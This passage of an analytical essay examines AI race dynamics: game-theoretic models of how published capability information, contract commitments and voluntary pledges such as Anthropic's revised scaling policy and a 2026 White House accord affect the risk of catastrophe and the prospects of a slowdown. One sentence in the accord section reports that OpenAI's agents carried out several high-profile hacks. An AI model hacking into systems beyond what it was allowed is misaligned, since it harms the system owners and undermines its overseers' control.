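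Suppose enmity is 1, capabilities are public, and a side's chance of winning is *p*. If it lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, that chance rises by *m* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *m* is decisiveness. The gain is that increase multiplied by its safety level, and the loss is *p* × *d*. The two are equal when its safety is 1/[*m*(1 − *p*)], so it chooses that level, or 1 if that is smaller. In a dead heat *p* is 1/2, so both sides choose safety of 2/*m* when decisiveness is above 2. When decisiveness is 2 or less, they take no risks, even though they know they are level.

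Solving the same condition for unequal rivals gives the following risks of disaster.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Decisiveness of 2 | Decisiveness of 6 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 19% | 0% |

Publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous when rivals learn that they are close, because both then take less care over safety. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can be more careful. When a lead in capability is more likely to decide who wins, close races become much more dangerous and a large lead becomes more secure.

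When each side knows only its own capability, it can't be sure whether it is safely ahead or hopelessly behind, so it responds less to changes in decisiveness. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, risk therefore falls faster in a public race than in a private one. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity of 0.9 and a capability ceiling of 1.44, the public race is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the private race is more dangerous, until luck matters so much that neither side takes any risks. A race in which nobody knows even their own capability is never more dangerous than a private race.

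According to an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), public information makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is extreme. The published article calls the required level high, which seems fairer, because at a decisiveness of 6 a team that is behind by 0.5 still wins about one time in twenty. The leader therefore doesn't have to be certain of victory for publicity to do harm.

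The harm from publicity doesn't keep growing with decisiveness either. In this example, publicity adds danger when decisiveness is above 6 but adds almost none when the higher score always wins. In that case, with the same enmity and ceiling, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are public or private.

A higher ceiling makes the difference last. Write *e* for enmity and *µ* for the ceiling, and suppose that the higher score always wins and that *µ* is at least *e* + 1. The risk is then (*e* + 1)²/(3*µ*²) when each side knows only its own capability, and (3*eµ* − *e*²)/(3*µ*²) when capabilities are public. Public information is worse whenever

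*µ* > [(*e* + 1)² + *e*²] / (3*e*).

With enmity of 0.5, the ceiling has to be above about 1.67. With enmity of 1, every ceiling in the range these formulas cover is high enough. Both the draft and the published article print (*e* + 1)³, apparently by mistake for (*e* + 1)². The cube would make the two risks equal at enmity of 1 and a ceiling of 3, where the public risk is actually 8/27 and the private risk 4/27.

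The table also shows that near-ties are not always the most dangerous case. At a decisiveness of 2, a tie carries no risk, while a lead of 0.5 or 1 leaves an 8 percent risk, all of it from a laggard that cuts corners and gets lucky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A chart that shows one laboratory well behind is therefore not necessarily reassuring.

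### What makes a race decisive

Decisiveness depends on how predictably research produces results. If nobody knows which of many ideas will work, a less capable team may find the right one first. Extra resources produce more predictable gains when the next system is a larger version of the last.

In the 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues applied this to AI. If developers come to believe that known algorithms will produce transformative AI with enough data and computing power, small differences between the leading teams may be decisive, especially if important abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. They conclude that teams would then be safer hiding how well they are doing, but that openness is safer if progress still depends on unpredictable discoveries.

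A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. The United States went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

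If AI development follows the same course, publishing information about capabilities will be safest early on and most dangerous near the end. This is a problem for supporters of shared tracking, because evidence about loss of control is also likely to be most convincing near the end. The publications that could best persuade rivals to slow down might therefore appear when a ranking does the most harm.

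Competitors' beliefs about how decisive the race is can matter as much as how decisive it actually is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded excitement about rapid, certain progress could lead rivals to take risks for an advantage that doesn't exist. A laboratory that doesn't expect a decisive race might also cut corners because it thinks its rival expects one.

### Cases from earlier races

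Emery-Xu and colleagues match their model to four historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the United States that it was close behind, and the Americans sped up their delayed satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly from the 1970s and set off no comparable race. These two cases fit the model's prediction that publicity is dangerous when rivals are close.

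When one side is far ahead, public information about the gap should make the weaker side less likely to race. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to develop nuclear weapons, but chose peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than a race they were unlikely to win. Secrecy made competition over long-range missiles worse. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

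These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are a weak test of the model because the researchers chose them to illustrate it. The researchers acknowledge that the Space Race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races. Two of the American examples also count against the idea that a leader relaxes when it discovers it is far ahead. The United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, four years after it learned how few the Soviet Union had. The Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

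### When the losers' systems are dangerous too

In the argument so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. That may be roughly right if one team finds a new algorithm that puts it far ahead of everyone else. If progress is gradual, the losers will also have powerful systems, and the safety of those systems will matter too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues represent this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. The winner's weight is between 0.5 and 1, and a weight of 1 gives the original model.

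In the earlier example, two teams had an enmity of 1 and a capability ceiling of 3, and neither knew any capability. A team that lowered its safety by *d* from full safety gained *d*/3 and lost *d*/2, so neither team did. If the winner's and the loser's safety count equally, the same cut lowers overall safety by only half as much. The team then loses only *d*/4, so it gains more than it loses. Both teams keep cutting until their safety falls to 0.75, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 25 percent.

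Each team now bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and depends more on its rival's care, much as countries do with pollution that crosses borders. Countries have cut sulphur emissions more than nitrogen oxides since 1985, which the researchers attribute to a country keeping a larger share of the benefit when it cuts its own sulphur. The loser of a race is also more likely to have low capability and low safety, so giving its choices more weight raises the risk further.

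When enmity is below 1, weak teams partly offset the risk by becoming more careful, because their safety affects the outcome even if they lose. When each team knows only its own capability, fairly strong teams then become the most reckless, and they are more likely to win. In the simulations, risk rises with the loser's weight whether capabilities are public, private or completely unknown.

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that policymakers in such a race should shift their attention from the weakest competitors to the strongest, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. They also caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

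### What the race models leave out

Each team in these models chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond when a rival neglects safety, or show restraint now to keep a rival cooperating later. Openness can help when firms respond to each other over time, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but it can also do harm. Bostrom points out that cooperation can break down if rivals learn which round will be the last, because neither can gain future cooperation by cooperating in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before it. Myerson's players stay friendly for the sake of a later game, so learning that no later game will follow could end their cooperation too.

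The teams also can't make agreements, even when both would benefit. Suppose enmity is 0.5, both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader chooses safety of 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. If both chose full safety, the leader would still win, and its payoff would rise to 1 and the laggard's to 0.5. But the laggard could then win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, which would give it almost 0.8. An agreement to choose full safety would therefore need enforcement, and the teams would need to know enough about each other to notice cheating. Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy could interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach.

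In these models, competitors also don't choose what to reveal. A real laboratory can publish a result that makes it look unbeatable and withhold one that shows a rival catching up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that future models let competitors disclose information voluntarily or spy on each other.

For public tracking, the models' most important omission is information about the danger itself. They assume that every team already knows exactly how likely a given safety level is to cause a disaster and how bad the disaster would be, and can learn only where it or its rivals stand. The models therefore cannot show that publishing evidence of danger is harmful, although people sometimes use them to argue against openness in general.

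A small change to the worked example shows how the two kinds of information interact. In the original example, enmity of 1 meant that losing was as bad as a disaster. Suppose a published report reveals both teams' capabilities and also persuades them that a disaster would be much worse than losing, with a payoff of −1 instead of 0. Losing is now halfway between winning and disaster, which is the same as enmity of 0.5. The risk was 15 percent when each team knew only its own capability, and it is 16 percent after the report, so the evidence about disaster almost offsets the risk added by revealing who is ahead. If the report persuaded them that the payoff from a disaster was −3, enmity would be 0.25 and the risk would fall to 8 percent.

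## The case that firms' investments close off a slowdown before it can be agreed

A laboratory that finds published evidence of danger convincing may still be unable to act on it. Scientists, managers and legislators can take years to agree on what a test result means, and in that time companies can sign ten-year contracts for computing power, each in a single day. By the time everyone agrees that a slowdown would be wise, these contracts may have made it financially ruinous. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *Who Can Say No?*. They argue that nobody can undo what the companies have already built, that investors have valued what is still to be built on the assumption that the companies will move fast, and that this investment prevents the companies from slowing down.

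A company pre-empts a slowdown when its early actions rule one out or make it less effective. It may not intend this and may only want enough computers to serve its customers. But its spending can make stopping more expensive for it and convince rivals that it will never stop. If it expects a legal limit, it may also rush to get ahead before the limit takes effect.

### What a contract does to the cost of stopping

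Suppose a company earns 10 from continuing its work and pays 8 for the computing power. Continuing leaves it with 2 and stopping leaves it with 0, so stopping costs it 2. It then signs a contract to pay the 8 whether or not it uses the computers. Continuing still leaves it with 2, but stopping now leaves it with −8, so stopping costs it 10. If its managers think the risk of continuing is equivalent to a loss of 5, they would stop before signing but continue afterwards. Because the company owes the 8 either way, only the 10 depends on their decision, so continuing is not a sunk-cost fallacy.

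The same thing can happen to the two laboratories in the earlier example, where slowing together was worth 4 to each, racing alone 3, racing together 2 and slowing alone 0. If a laboratory that slows down must pay *k* for computers it no longer needs, slowing together is worth 4 − *k* and slowing alone −*k*. A laboratory should then slow only if it thinks its rival will slow with a probability above (2 + *k*)/3, which is two-thirds when *k* is 0 and five-sixths when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is above 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence of danger could restore the assurance game, but only if it made racing look worse by more than the contracts had made slowing look worse.

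### How much the companies have committed

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a total that included both signed contracts and less definite plans.

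Anthropic's commitments are better documented because the company had to disclose them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it could sell shares to the public. Its filing of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

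Some of these contracts are much easier to leave than others, as Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) explains.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract |
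| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | From November 2026 | Only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Not given | With 90 days' notice, from the following March |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use, so at least $276 billion is under contracts like the one in the first example. By contrast, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had disclosed on 2 November was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval.

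In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The published totals count different things, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), so comparing them doesn't show whether Anthropic doubled its commitments in the autumn. A single dated deal is better evidence that the company kept taking on commitments. On 26 October, the month after Dario Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models, banks and investors announced $63 billion in financing for Broadcom chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports.

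Anthropic's income is far less certain than its costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued could therefore lose much of its income and still owe nearly all of its bills. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is just over four times the $17 billion that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

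Some of Anthropic's financing also rewards growth directly. Under a March 2026 deal, the company can cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would cost about $1.7 billion a year.

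Share listings bring in outside investors who may expect speed. SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised $75 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. However, Anthropic's new shareholders can't use their votes to force the company to race. Its founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more, which matters because the company will need to keep raising money.

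The listing also gave Anthropic more room to slow down. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts its proceeds from the listing at about $79.4 billion. Together these sums are nearly three times the computing bills due in the first year, so those bills would be a weak reason for Anthropic to race in 2027.

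### Investment that tells rivals one will not yield

Economists have long known that a company can gain by committing itself in advance. Suppose a company earns 10 while it has a market to itself. If a rival enters, the company can share the market and earn 4, or buy extra capacity for 3 and fight a price war, which leaves it with 2. The company would rather share, and the rival enters because it knows this. If the company buys the capacity before the rival decides, however, it has spent the 3 either way. Sharing then leaves it with 1 and a price war leaves it with 2, so it will fight. A rival that would lose money in a price war stays out, and the company keeps 7.

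This works only if the company can't undo the purchase and the rival can see it. A securities filing meets the second condition unusually well because false statements in it carry legal penalties. The kind of openness that might let laboratories confirm a slowdown can therefore also help one of them show that it doesn't intend to slow down.

But a commitment of this kind can backfire, as Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984). Looking tough helps a company if its rivals respond by retreating. If they fight harder instead, the company may do better to invest less and look harmless.

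In an assurance game, a laboratory has more reason to race when its rival commits to racing. With the payoffs above and no contracts, a laboratory that convinces its rival that it will always race gets 2 and gives up the chance of 4. A laboratory that hopes for a joint slowdown should therefore prefer short contracts that it can cancel. Long contracts suggest that a laboratory doesn't expect a joint slowdown, or that it has another reason to sign. Anthropic has an obvious reason, since its customers want more computing power than it can supply, but its rivals may still conclude from the contracts that it will keep racing.

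Fudenberg and Tirole found a more hopeful result in *Capital as a Commitment* (1983). In their model, two companies build up capital that they can't later get rid of, and each can see how much the other has built. Both may stop at a moderate size, because each knows that if it started building again, the other would too. Companies that can see each other's investments can therefore sustain a joint slowdown, provided they stop before they have overbuilt.

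### Deploying at an expected loss

The fear of coming second might lead a laboratory to deploy a system even when it expects to lose by doing so. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who can each deploy AGI. The leader, who deploys first, pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

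leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe harms both players equally, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. If *S* is below one-half, leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is. But leading is profitable only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*]. When this second threshold is higher than the first, Tan calls the range between them the suicide region. In that range, a player deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more as the follower.

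Suppose the winner takes everything, the system is safe with probability 0.8, investment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 200. Leading then beats following when the prize is above 12.5, but makes a profit only when the prize is above 62.5. With a prize of 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40. If the cost of catastrophe doubles to 400, the first value stays at 12.5 and the second rises to 112.5, so the suicide region grows. (Tan subtracts the two values in the wrong order, which gives the printed derivative the wrong sign, but the conclusion is right.)

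A player that trusts itself more than its rival has another reason to deploy first. If it puts the probability that its own system is safe at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, it expects to lose 60 as the follower. It would then deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, because it would expect to lose 50 as the leader. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not stop the race by itself and might speed it up.

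Tan compares leading only with following and leaves out the case in which neither player deploys, so the result may not hold in general. If it did, publishing evidence of danger would be useless or worse. In the first example, with a prize of 40, two players who both wait lose nothing, which is better than losing 18. The suicide region is exactly the range in which each player prefers leading to following but would rather both waited. That is an assurance game, so joint waiting can be stable.

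Tan answers that the race has already begun, so a player must expect its rival to go ahead. The result then depends on how sure the player is of this. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys if the player waits. A player who waits loses 40*q* on average and one who leads loses 18, so waiting is better if *q* is below 0.45. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles, leading loses 58 and waiting loses 80*q*, which raises the threshold to 0.725. Once there is a reasonable chance that the rival will hold back, greater danger makes a player more willing to wait. Fudenberg and Tirole had found a similar way to avoid a race over ordinary technologies in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), where two companies can both adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough.

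Sunk spending makes that escape harder. A player that has already paid the investment cost of 10 can't save the money by waiting. Leading then costs it only a further 8, so with the original cost of catastrophe it will wait only if *q* is below 0.2. It needs much stronger evidence that its rival will hold back than it did before investing.

Tan's other assumptions also favour racing. In the basic case the follower gets nothing, but in the example a follower's share of about 44 percent would be enough to stop either player from deploying before it was worthwhile for the two together. Followers in today's market get far more than nothing. Yeni Şafak reports that freely downloadable models trail proprietary ones by about four months, and that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. But Tan has in mind a future system powerful enough to dominate every rival, so today's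 market can't settle how much a follower would get.

The model also assumes that a catastrophe is equally likely whichever player leads, and that the follower can do nothing about it. But the rival might spend more time on safety if it felt less pressure once the player stepped back. If its chance of building a safe system rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the player's loss from following would be 10, and the player would rather follow than lead.

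Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A player that sees its rival is years from deployment has time to make its own system safe. But a trailing player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything.

### The rush before an announced limit

Governments might respond to published evidence by freezing every developer at its current level of capability. If companies expect a freeze, each has a reason to get further ahead first. Suppose a company can gain an extra month's lead by spending 3 units of money on hurried work. The lead is normally worth 1 unit, because rivals soon catch up, but it would be worth 10 if a freeze preserved it. Hurrying is worthwhile once the chance of a freeze is above two in nine, or about 22 percent. A published indicator that raised the perceived chance from 10 to 30 percent would therefore set off a rush before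 any freeze took effect.

Climate economists have studied the same problem, which Hans-Werner Sinn called the green paradox, for nearly two decades. An owner of oil or coal who expects much stricter climate policy has a reason to sell more now, which lowers prices and can raise emissions until the policy takes effect.

Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf tested the idea in *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (2014), using the American Acid Rain Program. Congress passed the program in 1990, but it did not limit power plants' sulphur emissions until 1995. In between, coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, and power plants may have burned somewhat more coal. But the researchers found no increase in the use of high-sulphur coal, whose owners had the most to lose. They concluded that the mechanism might be real, but that market conditions and other regulations had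 prevented the expected harm.

Derek Lemoine's *Green Expectations* (2017) found that coal futures rose after the US Senate's effort to pass a climate bill broke down in April 2010. Lemoine estimated that the prospect of the bill had already added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions, a small amount compared with annual US emissions of over 5 billion tons. Norman and Schlenker's *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (2024) found a larger effect. Oil futures fell on days when an earlier climate bill's odds rose on a prediction market, and they calculated that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 percent.

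A case from forestry is closer to the publication of a capability score, because landowners could judge how near they were to a legal limit on logging. American law restricts logging where the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker lives. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Lueck and Michael found that owners of North Carolina forests were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, if woodpeckers lived nearby.

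These studies suggest that people act before a limit they expect, but how much they rush depends on what they can do in time. An owner of standing trees can cut them within weeks, but an AI company can't expand that fast. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If a government gave three months' notice, companies could do little to increase their supply of chips, though they could move the chips they had from serving customers to research.

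The incentive to rush before a limit takes effect also depends on the limit's form. Freezing each company at its current level rewards those that hurried, while a single ceiling for all companies gives the leader no extra benefit for reaching it early. A government could also base a freeze on each company's position at a past date, so that progress made since then wouldn't raise its limit.

Expecting a limit can reduce investment. A company that thinks a rule will restrict its research in 2028 has less reason to commit to payments that run until 2036, and its lenders have more reason to refuse. This applies only to contracts the company has yet to sign. Evidence that convinces investors early can therefore keep a slowdown affordable, but the same evidence two years later may only make companies hurry to use what they have bought.

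### How firmly the contracts bind

In the first example, stopping cost the company 10 because its computers stood idle. If it could earn 7 by using them to serve more customers, stopping its original work would cost it only 3. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its computing power as a single pool and that its customers want more than is available. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers, who paid it $16.3 billion, while at least two-thirds of its computing bill went to training, research and internal use. It could have moved a good deal of the capacity behind that two-thirds to paying customers or safety research without breaking any contract.

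The capacity on order is harder to redirect. Anthropic's five largest deals by stated amount will cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. Customer demand would have to grow a great deal to use it all, and might grow less if models stopped improving. But customers would have less reason to leave if every laboratory slowed down, because no rival would have a newer model to offer. A joint slowdown should therefore cost each company less than slowing down alone. When the slowdown ended, a company could also use any computers it had moved to serving customers to speed up its research.

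Companies can renegotiate contracts, especially with a supplier that would suffer if they failed. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so either might prefer a longer payment schedule to a bankrupt customer. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic stops paying for the chips in the $63 billion deal, so it has a similar motive. But these ties also mean that more companies would lose money in a slowdown and might lobby against one. UA.News quotes a ratings analyst who thinks the Google-designed chips that Broadcom makes would be harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them.

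On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety requires, whatever the business pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to slow down only if the whole industry does, which is what a company in an assurance game would say. On that reading, the contracts have not yet removed the company's interest in a joint slowdown.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 despite their financial commitments, so the claim that investment prevents companies from slowing down is too strong. A partial pause is a mild test of that claim, however, because a company can temporarily use its computers for other work at little cost. A slowdown of several years would be much harder to pay for. Anthropic's disclosed commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030.

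## Whether voluntary pledges take the place of binding limits

Companies can also prevent a slowdown by making promises. If a promise reassures enough voters and legislators, the legislature may never pass a law limiting how fast companies develop AI. Economists who have studied this kind of self-regulation in other industries have found that it can leave the public better off.

### How a promise can keep a law away

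Getting a new law passed takes public time and money. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) showed that companies can prevent one by restraining themselves just enough that it is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose an industry does the public 10 units of harm. A law would cut the harm to 2, but campaigning for it would take 5 units' worth of the public's resources. The public loses 7 in total if it campaigns and 10 if it doesn't, so it campaigns. Now suppose the companies act first and cut the harm to 6. A law would then remove only another 4, which is less than the campaign would take, so nobody campaigns. The public loses 6 instead of 7, even though the industry does three times as much harm as the law would have allowed. The companies gain too if their own measures cost them less than the law would have.

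Maxwell and colleagues concluded that pre-emption can raise welfare, and the example shows why. To prevent a campaign, the companies must bring the harm below 7, the amount the public would have lost by campaigning. A public that judges the promise correctly therefore can't lose by accepting it. The companies keep the public out of politics by making it better off, whereas the company that bought extra capacity to keep a rival out of its market made entry less rewarding by threatening a fight.

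There is some evidence that companies respond this way. Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups had grown, which the researchers treated as a sign that regulation was more likely. Published evidence about AI could put similar pressure on laboratories. If test results convinced the public in the example that every harm was twice as large as it had thought, the law would leave a harm of 4, and the companies would have to bring the harm below 9 to prevent a campaign. That is 4.5 on the old scale, so they would have to do much more than before.

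The argument fails if the public misjudges the promise. If the companies claim to have cut the harm to 6 but have cut it only to 9, the public loses 9 when it could have lost 7. The public also loses if the companies keep their promise only until the campaign ends. Both problems are worse for AI than for chemicals, because researchers can measure what a factory releases, but nobody can directly observe the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

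Whether a pledge takes the place of a binding limit also depends on whether the public could have won that limit. In Lyon (2000), *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out an environmental tax. If the campaign in the example cost 12 instead of 5, the public would never start it, and even a weak pledge would be a gain.

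### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Unlike most pledges in the industry, this one could have limited how fast the company developed AI.

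Anthropic could always revise its safety policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Many people nevertheless understood the policy as a promise to stop even if other developers didn't.

Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called this version the policy's most significant update yet. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for security, alignment and other safety work that the company will publicly grade itself on. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

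The company's main reason was that stopping alone would achieve little while its rivals carried on. It also argued that no company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. For instance, protecting a model's weights from the best-equipped governments would need help from national security agencies. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a voluntary framework and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

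Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would help others agree on the dangers of AI. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the company's own review of the results. According to the review, the policy had led Anthropic to develop stronger safeguards and had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but it had not produced a consensus about how risky particular models were, especially in biology. Governments had also acted slowly. Mowshowitz objects that the new version of the policy gives up hard barriers and lets Anthropic release a model whenever it finds its own arguments convincing.

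Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to slow down makes sense in an assurance game, where slowing alone is the worst outcome. A promise to slow down whatever happens could therefore hurt the developer that keeps it, and rivals have reason to doubt that the developer would. But competitors who saw Anthropic withdraw one pledge will probably trust its next one less.

A pledge that applies only while a company has a lead will rarely apply if the leader keeps changing. Rankings of the laboratories then help determine whether the company has to consider pausing, and it no longer has to if a chart shows a rival catching up. Anthropic updated its policy again in May 2026.

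### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

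The accord was made in circumstances like those in the theory of pre-emption. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that elections were approaching, that OpenAI's agents had carried out several high-profile hacks, and that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to address public concern while avoiding new government rules. It was also a change for Trump, who had previously dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a hoax and whose officials had distrusted outside evaluators.

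The one-page text describes four layers of protection. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of them. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator should check them from outside. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

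The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI. It has no legal force and no penalties. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it doesn't assign a federal agency to supervise the companies or specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that the companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for or had promised to.

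Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements that a US government committee on foreign investment negotiates with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A negotiator would reject both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use the firmer "will" only for their regular meetings. This criticism is slightly unfair, because they also declare that they are "committed to doing this". But AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the accord sets no deadlines, so a company that had not yet appointed an auditor could always claim that it was about to.

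The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still enforce voluntary pledges through consumer law, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't*, a legal commentary on the pledges that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, gives the example of companies that the FTC pursued for falsely claiming to follow agreed privacy principles. On that reasoning, the FTC could act against a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one. However, it could not use the 2023 pledges to make companies slow down, because they did not pledge to do so.

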